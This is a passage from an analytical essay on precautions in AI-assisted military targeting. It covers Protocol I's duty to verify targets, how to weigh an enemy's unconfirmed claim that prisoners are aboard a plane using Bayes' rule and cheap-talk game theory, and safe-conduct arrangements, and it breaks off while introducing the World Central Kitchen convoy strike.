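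In the hypothetical case, a call to the office that arranges prisoner exchanges would provide evidence the software didn't have. But the call can save the prisoners only if the officer is allowed to hold fire based on the answer, without first persuading a superior who is looking at the same map and label.

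## What the duty to check requires of an AI-assisted attack

The officer's call to the exchange office is sensible and probably also a legal duty. Article 57 of Protocol I sets out the precautions required in an attack. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts most of these precautions as customary law. The article binds anyone who plans or decides on an attack, whether or not they use software.

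### Article 57 in order

The article opens with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including troop movements. Some lawyers think this only introduces the detailed rules that follow. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that it is binding on its own, because it covers more activities than those rules do.

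Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection, such as a hospital ship has, and that the protocol does not otherwise forbid the attack. According to Quéguiner, they need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but they must use the best means reasonably available. If time has passed since planning, they must also check whether the target has changed. The American database entry for the school at Minab was roughly a decade out of date when the missiles hit.

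Attackers must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least reduce it. During the Second World War, the Allies bombed some factories in occupied countries when the workers were away. If a plane has prisoners aboard, a smaller missile would not help, because any hit that brings the plane down will probably kill everyone. Waiting might help if the attacker can strike the cargo after the prisoners have got off.

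Attackers must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. The United States does not accept the second rule as customary law, as Schmitt and Schauss (2019) note in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*.

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large groups. They suspended the attacks for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to inspect the convoy. Its crew reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and NATO called off the operation.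 Quéguiner approves of the pause but says the planners should have had their doubts before the first attack.

The duty to cancel can continue after launch. In another incident that month, a NATO pilot noticed a church near the radar station he was attacking and steered his laser-guided weapon into some woods.

Finally, attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit. It is unclear whether this covers a radio call to a military plane, since the people aboard are hardly "the civilian population". With a slow ship, a warning can also help test the enemy's claim, because a captain taking prisoners to an agreed exchange has good reason to accept an inspection, unlike a captain carrying missiles.

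The *Tallinn Manual* points out that Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" for military operations at sea or in the air, instead of all feasible ones. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol treats "reasonable" as slightly less demanding, but calls the distinction tenuous. A battery on land that fires at a plane could arguably come under either standard, but the difference is unlikely to affect whether an officer should make a phone call to check.

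### What is feasible, and for whom

In 1956, the ICRC proposed a duty to take "all possible precautions". The states that negotiated Protocol I in the 1970s thought such an absolute duty unworkable, and some found "reasonable" too subjective, so they settled on "feasible". A 1980 weapons convention defines "feasible" as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and France have adopted the same definition for Protocol I.

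Renato Wolf, a legal scholar in Australia, argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) that a precaution is feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, the need for extra staff or targets that escape. Suppose switching to a slower model would halve the number of civilian objects that the software wrongly proposes as targets. The switch would prevent one error in every ten proposals if two in ten were wrong, but only one in every two hundred if one in a hundred were wrong. The same delay might be worth accepting in the first case but not in the second.

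Lawyers judge the attacker by what a reasonable commander in the same position would have concluded from the information available at the time. An officer who made the feasible checks, found nothing to support the claim that prisoners were aboard, and fired has not broken the law just because the claim turns out to be true. Ignoring a credible announcement is a failure in the duty to check, even if the announcement turns out to be a lie.

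The word "available" makes that test hard to apply. By Ukraine's account, its exchange officials knew that prisoners were on their way on 24 January 2024, but the air defenders near Kharkiv did not. If so, the officer who ordered the firing on the Il-76 may have acted reasonably on what he knew, while the army as a whole failed to use information it had. The officer's ignorance does not by itself excuse the army. A committee that advised the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets. Quéguiner likewise holds the intelligence service responsible for unreliable information and the commander responsible for a negligent decision. The duty to check therefore plausibly includes linking the exchange office to the air defence batteries, although a state can argue that the need for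 secrecy weighs against doing so.

### How much doubt is too much

When attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires them to treat that person as one. When they doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, for military action, Article 52(3) requires them to presume that it is not.

States have never applied these rules literally. Doing so would stop most attacks, because some doubt nearly always remains. Under the British manual, the rule protects a person only in cases of "substantial doubt" and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. A group of experts on air and missile warfare set the threshold at the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back.

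Schmitt and Schauss think the acceptable amount of doubt should rise with the value of the target, as long as the attacker has more than speculation to go on. The law professor Adil Haque wants a firmer minimum standard of evidence. He thinks the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected. In his view, the required certainty then rises quickly as the target's value falls, because killing an innocent person by mistake is worse than sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings moral philosophy into the law. Their version is probably closer to what states do. But it also gives a commander who overrates a target a reason to accept weak evidence that it is lawful, which is a danger when software ranks targets by value.

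### The American position since 2023

Until 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* rejected any legal duty to presume that people or objects are civilian, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The Pentagon reversed this position on 31 July 2023, and its personnel now have a legal duty to presume civilian status unless the available information indicates a military objective. The revision also added a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets, which Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* outlines. In announcing the change, the Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

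Some military lawyers disliked the new presumption. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) warns that it could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. In a companion article for the Lieber Institute, a lawyer who has advised on targeting argues that doubt almost always exists and that the manual does not state how much certainty overcomes the presumption. That is a fair complaint, although the treaty has the same gap. The legal publication Lawfare similarly argues that the effect of the change depends on how decision-makers may overcome the presumption.

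The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the manual since, but it has cut back the staff who help put it into practice, and the manual's presumption protects few people if nobody has the job of looking for them. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gutted the military's programme for preventing and responding to civilian harm, against the advice of senior officers. They write that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and that the reaction may lead to the programme's partial restoration. In August 2026, the Pentagon told Congress that it had a strong record of complying with the law of war, which Human Rights Watch disputes in *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026).

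### Doubt about the people inside a military target

Article 52(3) doesn't help the prisoners in the invented case, because it concerns objects that normally serve civilian purposes and nobody doubts that the transport plane is military. It would help if the doubt were about the vehicle itself, for example whether an airliner was carrying troops. A claim that a plane is a medical aircraft also concerns the plane's own status, and the duty to verify expressly covers special protection.

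Article 50(1) does not fit the announcement well either. It covers people whose status is uncertain, but the officer doesn't know whether the sixty people exist. The hold may contain prisoners of war, soldiers or no one, and neither prisoners of war nor soldiers are civilians. The article would apply more naturally if a drone had filmed sixty people in ordinary clothes boarding the plane. The officer would then have good reason to count them as civilians in the proportionality assessment unless there was evidence that they were soldiers.

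So an unconfirmed claim about people aboard a military target usually doesn't change the target's status, but it does bear on the attacker's duties to verify and to assess harm. The duty to verify continues even when everyone agrees that the plane is military, because an attacker cannot judge whether harm would be excessive without finding out who might suffer it. Quéguiner says that the information gathered before an attack must cover more than the nature of the target. Schmitt and Schauss set a low threshold for taking precautions to reduce harm, which is any likelihood of harm above mere speculation. A ministry's announcement on a day when the two sides have planned an exchange is well above that threshold.

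It is still disputed whether the proportionality rule covers prisoners at all. The San Remo Manual supports counting them at sea, since its definition of collateral casualties includes civilians "or other protected persons", but the platform-based rule weighs against counting people inside a warship.

Lawyers also disagree about how to count harm that is possible but not certain. The experts on air and missile warfare read "expected" harm as harm that is more likely than not, so the assessment would leave out a claim with a 40% chance of being true. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0 thought that harm counts in full once the attacker expects it, and not at all if it is a mere possibility. A minority thought that less likely harm should count for less, and Schmitt and Schauss agree. The minority view is better suited to claims by an enemy, which are rarely certain either way.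 Under an all-or-nothing rule, a small change in an officer's confidence could determine whether sixty lives count in full or not at all.

### Where a claim enters the process

Wolf divides AI-assisted targeting into stages and argues that the duty to verify applies at each one, because a mistake at any stage can kill civilians.

At the stage of *legal qualification*, people decide which classes of person or object they may attack, such as "enemy military transport planes". Wolf sees no sign that armed forces use AI for this. People usually make this decision before any particular plane takes off, so a claim about its passengers comes too late to affect the decision. The commander therefore has to write the exceptions in advance, including one for flights under a safe conduct, and specify what to do when someone reports prisoners aboard.

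*Classification* means deciding whether a particular object belongs to the class. Software may use the feature that makes the object a lawful target, or a proxy that tends to accompany it, such as a crate of a certain shape for a missile. Negative features, which rule a target out, are the most important kind for claims about who is aboard, though Wolf sets them aside to keep the argument simple. In one of Wolf's examples, a person with nine of ten suspicious features has a 90% chance of being a lawful target, but if the tenth feature points the other way, the chance falls to 0.1%. A system with no field for prisoners cannot make this kind of correction.

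Wolf says a reviewer can catch a wrong classification either by looking at the software's data and asking whether the result seems right, or by checking a feature the software has not used. As an illustration, Wolf uses a 2024 report, whose accuracy is disputed, in the Israeli magazine +972. It said that Israel had used a system called Lavender to rate most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 as possible militants, and that operators checked only whether each proposed target was a man. Such a check would add a feature, but it could not catch a man wrongly rated as a militant. A call to the exchange office adds a feature that bears directly on the claim.

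At the stage of *identification and location*, the attacker confirms that the object on the screen is the one on the list. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it had mistaken the building for another. A sound decision about what to attack does not prevent this kind of error. The attacker can also match a claim to the wrong object, since the ministry's post may be true but concern a different plane.

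Wolf also applies the duty to the choice of method, which comes between legal qualification and classification. If an army says it has no time to check but has adopted software that produces targets faster than its staff can review them, it has caused much of the shortage itself. It should also have to justify adopting the software, by comparing the number of errors with the number a slower method makes. Wolf sees no reason to assume that the slower method always makes fewer.

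### What the software should record and do

No treaty tells designers how to build a screen, but some requirements follow from these duties. The most basic is to keep apart what someone claims, what a sensor has observed and what a person or program has inferred. In the invented case, suppose that the software recommends an attack at 10:00 and the plane leaves range at 10:11. At 10:05, the record might look like this:

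| Time | Entry | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday, 16:10 | Long crates beside the runway | Observed | Satellite image |
| Yesterday, 16:25 | The crates hold missiles | Inferred | Image classifier, score 0.9 |
| 09:58 | A large transport plane takes off | Observed | Radar |
| 10:00 | The crates are on this plane | Inferred | Software, from earlier flights |
| 10:02 | Sixty prisoners are aboard | Claimed | Enemy defence ministry, one post with six copies |
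| 10:05 | An exchange is due today | Claimed | The attacker's own exchange office, by telephone |

Nobody has observed the contents of the hold, and an officer who sees only "probable missile delivery" would not know that. The table also shows that "claimed" does not mean "doubtful", since the last entry is a claim by people who should know.

Because the attacker has a duty to update old information, a database entry should record the date someone last looked at the object, which may be years before the date someone last edited the entry. Each inference should link to the observation behind it, so that if an analyst withdraws an image, the inference about missiles and the recommendation based on it also lose their support.

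The software should flag conflicts, so it needs rules for what counts as one. A plane can carry both missiles and prisoners, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other. A conflict exists if the ministry names an airfield that the plane didn't use. The software should then show the officer both statements without deciding which is correct, because the ministry may have made a mistake about a real flight.

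When a new claim arrives, the software should reopen every case it might concern, including targets a commander has already approved. If the post gives no tail number and three transport planes are in the air, all three should be marked "possible match". Dropping the claim because it can't be matched to a single plane would repeat the failure in the invented case, where nobody connected the message to the plane. The alert should also reach the crew after launch if they can still divert or destroy the missile.

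A reopened case must go to a named person, with the telephone number of someone who might know the answer and the latest time at which the battery can fire. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel when something "becomes apparent", and information in a database is not apparent until a person sees it. The system should also save what the officer could see when deciding, since a reasonable commander's judgement depends on that information. Wolf adds the longer-term task of measuring how often the software's proposals are wrong. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether an extra check is worthwhile.

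### Liars and lost minutes

One objection is that the duty to check rewards lying. If every post about prisoners reopens a case, the enemy can post one for every flight and get some planes through while staff are busy checking.

Reopening a case does not mean holding fire, however. In the invented case, the battery can prepare to launch while the officer makes the call. If a shot at 10:10 is as good as one at 10:03, the call causes no military disadvantage. If the chance of a hit falls with every minute, the delay does cause one, and the officer may weigh it. The duty covers only what is feasible, so it ends when no useful checks remain.

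Checking would also take less staff time than one might expect. The American campaign against Iran settled at about 400 targets a day. At that pace, if the enemy made claims about one target in twenty and each took ten minutes to check, the work would take 200 minutes a day. If the enemy made a claim about every target, it would take about 67 hours a day, or three desks staffed day and night. The claims would not arrive evenly, though, and a first day with more than 1,000 targets could overwhelm those desks.

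The weakness of the reply is that an attacker can interpret "feasible" to suit itself. Quéguiner reports that critics of the 2003 American air campaign in Iraq found that the military assessed expected civilian harm fairly well for planned targets, but much worse for targets that appeared suddenly. Quéguiner accepts that sudden targets need a faster procedure based on criteria set beforehand, but insists that it must leave room for precautions. An army can agree on those criteria, test its telephone links and decide who may hold a launch before any plane takes off. An army that skipped these steps has a poor excuse for claiming at 10:02 that no precautions are feasible.

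If the exchange office doesn't answer by 10:10, Article 57 does not oblige the officer to let the plane go. But the unconfirmed claim still has some weight in the officer's decision whether to fire.

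## How much weight to give a claim that may be a lie

An officer whose call goes unanswered must still decide how much weight to give the ministry's announcement. Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, but it needs three numbers, and in war all three are guesses. Trying the rule with invented figures still shows which guesses matter most.

### What one announcement is worth

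Suppose 5% of the enemy's military transport flights carry prisoners. The enemy announces this on 90% of those flights, and makes the same announcement falsely on 10% of the others. Bayes' rule is:

> P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(C | H) × P(H) + P(C | not H) × P(not H)]

H means that prisoners are aboard, and C means that the enemy claims they are. P(H) is the base rate, the probability that prisoners are aboard before any claim is made. Here it is 0.05, so P(not H) is 0.95. The upright bar means "given", so P(C | H) is the probability of a claim when prisoners are aboard (0.9), and P(C | not H) is the probability of a claim when they are not (0.1). The officer wants P(H | C), the probability that prisoners are aboard given the claim. It is (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95), or about 32%.

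Out of 1,000 flights, 50 carry prisoners, and the enemy announces 45 of them. The enemy also falsely announces prisoners on 95 of the other 950 flights. So 45 of the 140 announcements are true, or about 32%. Many people would guess a much higher share, because they think about how reliably the enemy announces real prisoners and forget how many flights have none.

Now suppose each announcement mentions 65 prisoners, the number Russia gave for the Il-76. The table shows what happens if only the rate of false announcements changes.

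| False announcements on other flights | True and false announcements per 1,000 flights | Chance that prisoners are aboard | Expected number aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 true, about 10 false | 83% | 54 |
| 10% | 45 true, 95 false | 32% | 21 |
| 50% | 45 true, 475 false | 9% | 6 |

The expected number aboard is 65 multiplied by the chance that the claim is true. The result, 21, is an average over many such announcements, since any one plane carries either all 65 or none of them.

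The officer reads the same words in all three cases. The share of real prisoner flights that the enemy announces matters little by comparison. If it were 60% instead of 90%, the middle figure would fall from 32% to 24%.

The base rate depends on which flights the officer counts. Perhaps 5% of all transport flights carry prisoners, but half of those that land near the exchange point on the day of an exchange do. With a base rate of 50%, the same announcement makes it 90% likely that prisoners are aboard. However, an enemy who wants to be believed will save its lies for exchange days. If it makes false announcements about half of that day's flights without prisoners, the probability drops to 64%.

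A base rate of zero is the worst choice, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so no evidence could change the officer's estimate. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic science, describes the remedy, which the statistician Dennis Lindley called "Cromwell's rule", as keeping even very remote possibilities in mind when making critical decisions. Targeting software with no category for prisoners in effect sets the probability that prisoners are aboard to zero.

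### A second report may add nothing

Working in odds makes it easier to add more evidence. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The announcement is nine times as likely with prisoners aboard as without them (0.9 ÷ 0.1), so it multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 19, which is the same 32%.

Suppose the attacker also has an agent near the airfield, who reports prisoners 80% of the time when they board a plane and mistakenly reports them 10% of the time when none do. A report of prisoners multiplies the odds that they are aboard by eight, to 72 to 19, or 79%. If the agent reports none, the odds fall to 2 to 19, or about 10%. Either report is much more informative than the announcement alone.

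This works only if the agent's mistakes have nothing to do with the enemy's lies. If the enemy parades sixty-five men in prison clothes past the fence before a missile flight, the agent's report is a product of the same deception as the announcement and doesn't independently confirm it.

If the second report is instead a news article that repeats the ministry's post, the right answer is still 32%. An officer who treats the article as new evidence multiplies the odds by nine again and gets 81 to 19, or 81%. That raises the officer's estimate slightly more than the agent did, although nobody has looked at the plane. Counting the post and six copies as seven separate reports would push the figure above 99.999%.

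Governments have made this mistake with far more at stake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several Western intelligence reports seemed to confirm one another that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. The Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* concluded that they all used information from forged documents that a former Italian spy had been trying to sell. The Pentagon and the White House were also eager for such reports, which gave people less reason to ask where each one came from.

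Engineers who design sensor networks use the term "data incest" for treating reports as independent when they share a source. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) gives the formula for multiplying beliefs as if they were independent and labels it "WRONG!" Working out the correct formula requires knowing who heard what from whom. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) therefore recommends keeping reports independent from the start instead of correcting them later with complicated mathematics. It adds that the data attached to a report rarely shows which other sources influenced it.

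A simple safeguard is to count each source once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models receive six reports that come from only two sources. In one version, the researchers tell the model to use only the earliest original report from each source. That rule would have stopped the seven web pages from counting as seven. But it can also discard information, since an agent who looks at the plane twice, an hour apart, may learn something new the second time. Another version therefore gives the model only a general warning against counting too much or too little.

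Asking a second AI model is a poor substitute for asking a second source. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes. These were written tests, not intelligence files, but there is little reason to expect two models reading the same forged manifest to do better.

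### The enemy chooses how often to lie

The enemy chooses how often to make false announcements, partly by watching how the attacker responds, so the 10% rate is not a fixed property like the failure rate of a radar.

If every announcement makes the attacker hold fire, the enemy gains by announcing prisoners on every flight. Once it does so on all 950 flights without prisoners, an announcement means a 4.5% chance of prisoners, slightly below the 5% base rate. If the attacker ignores all announcements, a government that really is flying prisoners gains nothing by giving notice and may stop. If it stops, the attacker can no longer learn anything from silence. When the enemy announces 90% of its prisoner flights, a plane without an announcement has only about a 0.6% chance of carrying prisoners. If it never announces them, that chance returns to 5%.

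Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", meaning statements that affect the speaker only through the listener's response. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain it with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability while her employer does not. In their first example, Sally would enjoy the demanding job if she were able and hate it if she were less able. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can ask her. In their second example, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would call herself able in either case, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

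The ministry's announcement looks like the second example, because the enemy wants the plane to land safely whatever is aboard. If so, the officer should ignore the announcement.

But the two sides share some interests. The enemy gets its captured soldiers back in the exchange, and a lie that wrecks the arrangement leaves them in captivity. Farrell and Rabin describe a third kind of case, based on work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate, but only a little. The speaker's claims can then be somewhat informative, and the closer the two sides' interests, the more informative they can be. A ministry that expects monthly exchanges for years has more reason to be truthful than one that expects the war to end next week.

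Farrell and Rabin also point out that a listener who ignores everything is never irrational. If the employer pays no attention, Sally may as well talk nonsense, and if she talks nonsense, the employer is right to ignore her. They find this absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. People normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, so an enemy with a reason to lie may not always do so.

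Suppose the officer holds fire whenever the chance that prisoners are aboard is at least 20%. A calculating enemy can then lie about 19% of its flights without prisoners, or four lies for every true announcement, and still be believed. If it lies more often, the officer starts shooting at announced flights, including those that do carry prisoners. If the officer instead requires a 50% chance, the enemy can tell only one lie for each true announcement and still be believed. A higher threshold allows fewer lies, but it gives prisoners less protection if the enemy misjudges the limit.

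In game theory, the usual solution to this kind of problem is for the attacker to fire at random on some of the planes said to carry prisoners, often enough that the enemy gains nothing by lying. An officer could hardly defend this in law, because the duty to take precautions applies to each attack separately, and discouraging future lies would not justify firing on a plane that probably holds prisoners.

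### Claims that cost something to fake

A claim is more believable when making it would hurt a liar more than an honest speaker. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a government to make its signals costly. It can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops, or tie its hands by creating a cost it will suffer later if it does not do what it said. In Fearon's model, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff, and Fearon finds it puzzling that real leaders sometimes do. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of cost and tests all four in experiments. Each made signals more credible when the cost was high, and one of the new kinds, which Quek calls reducible costs, could do so even when the cost was low.

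A list of the prisoners' names takes the enemy almost no effort to write, because a government that holds prisoners knows their names whether or not it has put them on the plane. But a false list can be exposed later. If the plane lands safely and the named men do not reach the crossing that afternoon, the exchange office and sixty-five families will know that the government lied. The risk of exposure deters only a government that wants to be believed in the future.

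Allowing someone to inspect the hold before take-off delays an honest government by an hour, but forces a lying one to unload its missiles or be caught.

Even an imperfect check by the attacker changes the incentive to lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) studies this kind of situation by adding evidence of deception to a cheap-talk game. Suppose the officer holds fire only when the agent near the airfield also reports prisoners. A false announcement then prevents an attack one time in ten, and a true one eight times in ten. The enemy has much less to gain from lying, but two in ten flights that really carry prisoners are left open to attack.

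### Models of shields and false surrender

There is more formal work on human shields than on perfidy. Humphreys (2026), in *Human shields*, models rebels who decide what share of their fighters to place among civilians, and a state that decides whether to attack there. The state attacks only if

> r > θ ÷ k

where r is the share of fighters among the civilians, θ is how much the state minds killing civilians, and k is how effectively an attack there kills fighters. If everyone knows θ and k, the rebels raise r exactly to the limit and stop. With θ at 0.3 and k at 0.6, they hide half of their fighters, and no attack takes place. The state's restraint encourages shielding, while its threat to attack limits it.

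Violence occurs in the model when the rebels don't know how much the state cares about civilians. The states that care least attack, which reveals how little they care. Humphreys considers whether rebels might want to draw fire to expose the state. This can happen only under narrow conditions, for instance if the rebels care more about reputation than the state does. Parts of the model are unfinished, and the result that nobody attacks when both sides are fully informed depends on how fast the costs of violence rise.

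The model bears on the dispute over whether to give human shields less weight. *Human Shields* (2017), a legal paper, argues that relaxing shields' protection would do little to deter people unscrupulous enough to use them. In Humphreys' model, under full information, rebels use fewer shields when θ is lower. But Humphreys expects that under uncertainty, a state facing less punishment for civilian deaths would attack more, so civilians could still be worse off.

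The model does not cover a false claim about prisoners, because its civilians are really there and both sides can see them. The uncertainty in the model is about how much the attacker cares about harming civilians, whereas the officer does not know whether there are any prisoners in the hold.

The nearest thing to a model of perfidy is about surrender. Dollery and Parsons (2007) discuss the historian Niall Ferguson's "Captor's Dilemma", a variation on the Prisoner's Dilemma. A soldier who sees raised hands gains by accepting a real surrender but may die if it is false. If captors shoot people who surrender, enemies who want to give up keep fighting. Ferguson argued that this helped to prolong the Second World War, and that large numbers of enemy troops gave up only after the Allies adopted policies that encouraged surrender. Similarly, an attacker who ignores true claims about who is aboard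 can lose future exchanges.

James Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* also uses game theory, explaining the laws of war as shared expectations that each side upholds because the other does. In its data on twentieth-century wars, compliance was better when both sides had ratified a treaty, and violations tended to come early. This makes the officer's job harder, because early in a war the attacker has the shortest record from which to estimate how often the enemy lies.

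### Firing now, checking or waiting

Of the 140 flights announced in the first example, 45 have prisoners aboard and 95 do not. Suppose a shot fired at once brings the plane down 80% of the time, while a shot fired after five minutes of checking does so 60% of the time. The check is as accurate as the agent near the airfield. The attacker's third option is to let every announced plane land and try to destroy its cargo after everyone has got off, which works 40% of the time.

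| What the attacker does | Prisoner flights shot down (of 45) | Other flights or their cargo destroyed (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at once | 36 | 76 |
| Checks, then fires unless the check shows prisoners | 5 | 51 |
| Lets the plane land and attacks the cargo | 0 | 38 |

Checking saves 31 planeloads of prisoners and lets 25 more of the other flights through. Most of those 25 get through because of the delay. If a shot after five minutes were as accurate as an immediate one, checking would let only eight more flights through, all because of false alarms. It is therefore better to start checking as soon as the claim arrives.

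Checking is not always the better choice. If each of the other flights carried missiles that would kill several hundred people, letting 25 more through could lead to more deaths than the check prevented. A check is also useless if neither result would change the decision. An officer who would hold fire even at a 10% chance of prisoners, or fire even at 79%, has no reason to spend five minutes on it.

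Schmitt and Schauss suggest a similar comparison for deciding whether a precaution is feasible. The attacker multiplies each military disadvantage by its probability and does the same for the civilian harm at risk. The attacker may skip the precaution only if the total military disadvantage is excessive compared with the total civilian harm, so a slight disadvantage would not be enough. They mention only civilians in their formula, not prisoners.

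Waiting has some value even when nobody is checking, because new information may arrive between 10:05 and 10:08, and shooting down the plane at 10:05 can't be undone. With a slow ship, the attacker can also repeat the check. A second independent report of no prisoners would lower the chance that prisoners are aboard from about 10% to about 2%.

### What the arithmetic cannot settle

The biggest problem is that the inputs are hard to estimate. Suppose the attacker has learned the truth about ten flights without prisoners, and the enemy had falsely announced prisoners on one of them. The estimated rate of lying is then 10%, but with so few cases the usual 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. Across that range, the chance that an announced flight has prisoners aboard could fall from about 95% to about 10%. The record is probably biased as well, because the attacker may never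 discover the lies that worked.

A screen that shows "32%" hides all of this, and the same number can stand for very different situations. If one source makes it four times as likely that prisoners are aboard and another, equally good, makes it a quarter as likely, the two cancel out and the officer sees the base rate, as if nobody had reported anything. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* notes that many people find this unsatisfying. They have a point, because a conflict between two good sources is a strong reason to look again.

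The probability also doesn't settle what to do. *A defense of Columbo* separates believing something from acting on it, because the right action depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. An officer who allows for doubt about the prisoners should also allow for doubt about the missiles. In the earlier example of crates beside a runway, the chance that the missiles were on the plane was about 65%. If the officer compared only expected deaths and treated the two uncertainties as unrelated, firing would be better only if the missiles would otherwise kill more than 32 people. With the table's other two rates of lying, the threshold would be 9 or 83.

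The law does not require that comparison, and nobody can count military advantage in lives anyway. Schmitt and Schauss multiply value by probability on both sides, but they warn against using their formulas mechanically and decline to name a threshold. Armed forces express their standards in words. American ground forces in Iraq and Afghanistan needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. For drone strikes outside active war zones, the Obama administration required "near certainty" that no civilians would die, as a matter of policy rather than law.

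*Double Standards* (2021), a study of American drone strikes in Pakistan, credits the near-certainty standard with changing the targeting process in ways that protected civilians. But if the enemy falsely announces prisoners on half of the flights that carry none, the officer can be 91% sure that the plane has no prisoners aboard, and the standard doesn't specify whether 91% counts as near certainty.

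The calculation still helps intelligence staff decide what to find out. In this example, the result depends mostly on how often the enemy lies and how many flights carry prisoners on a day like this one, and staff can start collecting both figures before the next plane takes off.

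## Notifications, safe conducts and digital emblems

Besides estimating how often the enemy lies, governments can agree before a plane takes off on how each side will announce protected journeys and how the other side may check the announcements. The arrangement for hospital ships allows the most thorough check.

### Hospital ships

The ICRC explains that under the Second Geneva Convention of 1949, a government that wants to use a hospital ship must send its name and description to the enemy ten days before it goes into service. The description includes the ship's tonnage, its length and the number of masts and funnels, so a submarine crew can compare an unfamiliar ship with the notice. In return, the enemy may not attack or capture the ship.

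Article 31, which the *Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention* (2017) covers under "Right of Control and Search", also lets an enemy warship stop and search a hospital ship, send it away, set its course and control its radio. In serious circumstances the warship may hold it for up to seven days. The convention bars hospital ships from using secret codes, so the enemy can listen to their messages.

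American forces knew in 1945 that Japan had designated the Tachibana Maru as a hospital ship, but they discovered the mortar shells aboard only by opening boxes. Such a search is possible only when the target can stop and a warship is close by. Its result also goes out of date, since a ship can load ammunition after passing inspection.

### Safe conduct for a prisoner exchange

A safe conduct is a promise not to attack a particular ship or aircraft on a particular journey. For a prisoner exchange, the two governments agree on it directly or through a neutral go-between. A useful agreement identifies the ship or aircraft and gives its route, hours of travel and a radio frequency for contact. Each government then has to order its forces to let the ship or aircraft pass.

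Under the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual*, an aircraft with a safe conduct is protected only while it follows the agreement, which includes keeping to its agreed role and being available for inspection. The inspection has to take place on the ground, preferably after loading. The warring parties can also have the flight run by a third party that has no reason to carry hidden weapons. In October 2020, for example, planes chartered by the ICRC flew more than 1,000 detainees home between the two sides in Yemen's war.

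The agreement must also describe the plane in terms that air defence crews can observe. A radar operator can't read a tail number but can see whether a track follows an agreed corridor at the agreed time. If the hypothetical plane had a safe conduct, the officer could check its track against the agreed route and time in seconds. Without one, he would still have to consider the ministry's announcement, because a careless government may put prisoners on an unlisted flight. That may have happened with the Il-76, since Ukraine says nobody told it about the flight.

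Even a detailed safe conduct fails if it doesn't reach the crew that fires. In the spring of 1945, the United States promised safe passage to the Awa Maru, a Japanese ship delivering relief supplies for Allied prisoners. The navy radioed its submarines about the voyage. On 1 April the submarine Queenfish picked up a ship on radar in thick fog, took it for a destroyer and sank it. More than 2,000 people died and one survived. A court martial found the submarine's commander guilty of negligence. The Awa Maru was also carrying war materials, which the Americans could have discovered only by searching the ship.

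### The World Central Kitchen convoy

Aid organisations working in a war zone usually notify the armed forces of their routes, a practice known as deconfliction. On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli strikes in Gaza hit three vehicles of World Central Kitchen, a food charity, and killed seven aid workers. The charity had given the Israeli authorities detailed notice.

The fullest public account is the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), published by Australia's foreign ministry. Its author, Mark Binskin, a former head of the Australian armed forces, could not compel evidence, but he questioned the Israeli investigators and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone footage without sound.

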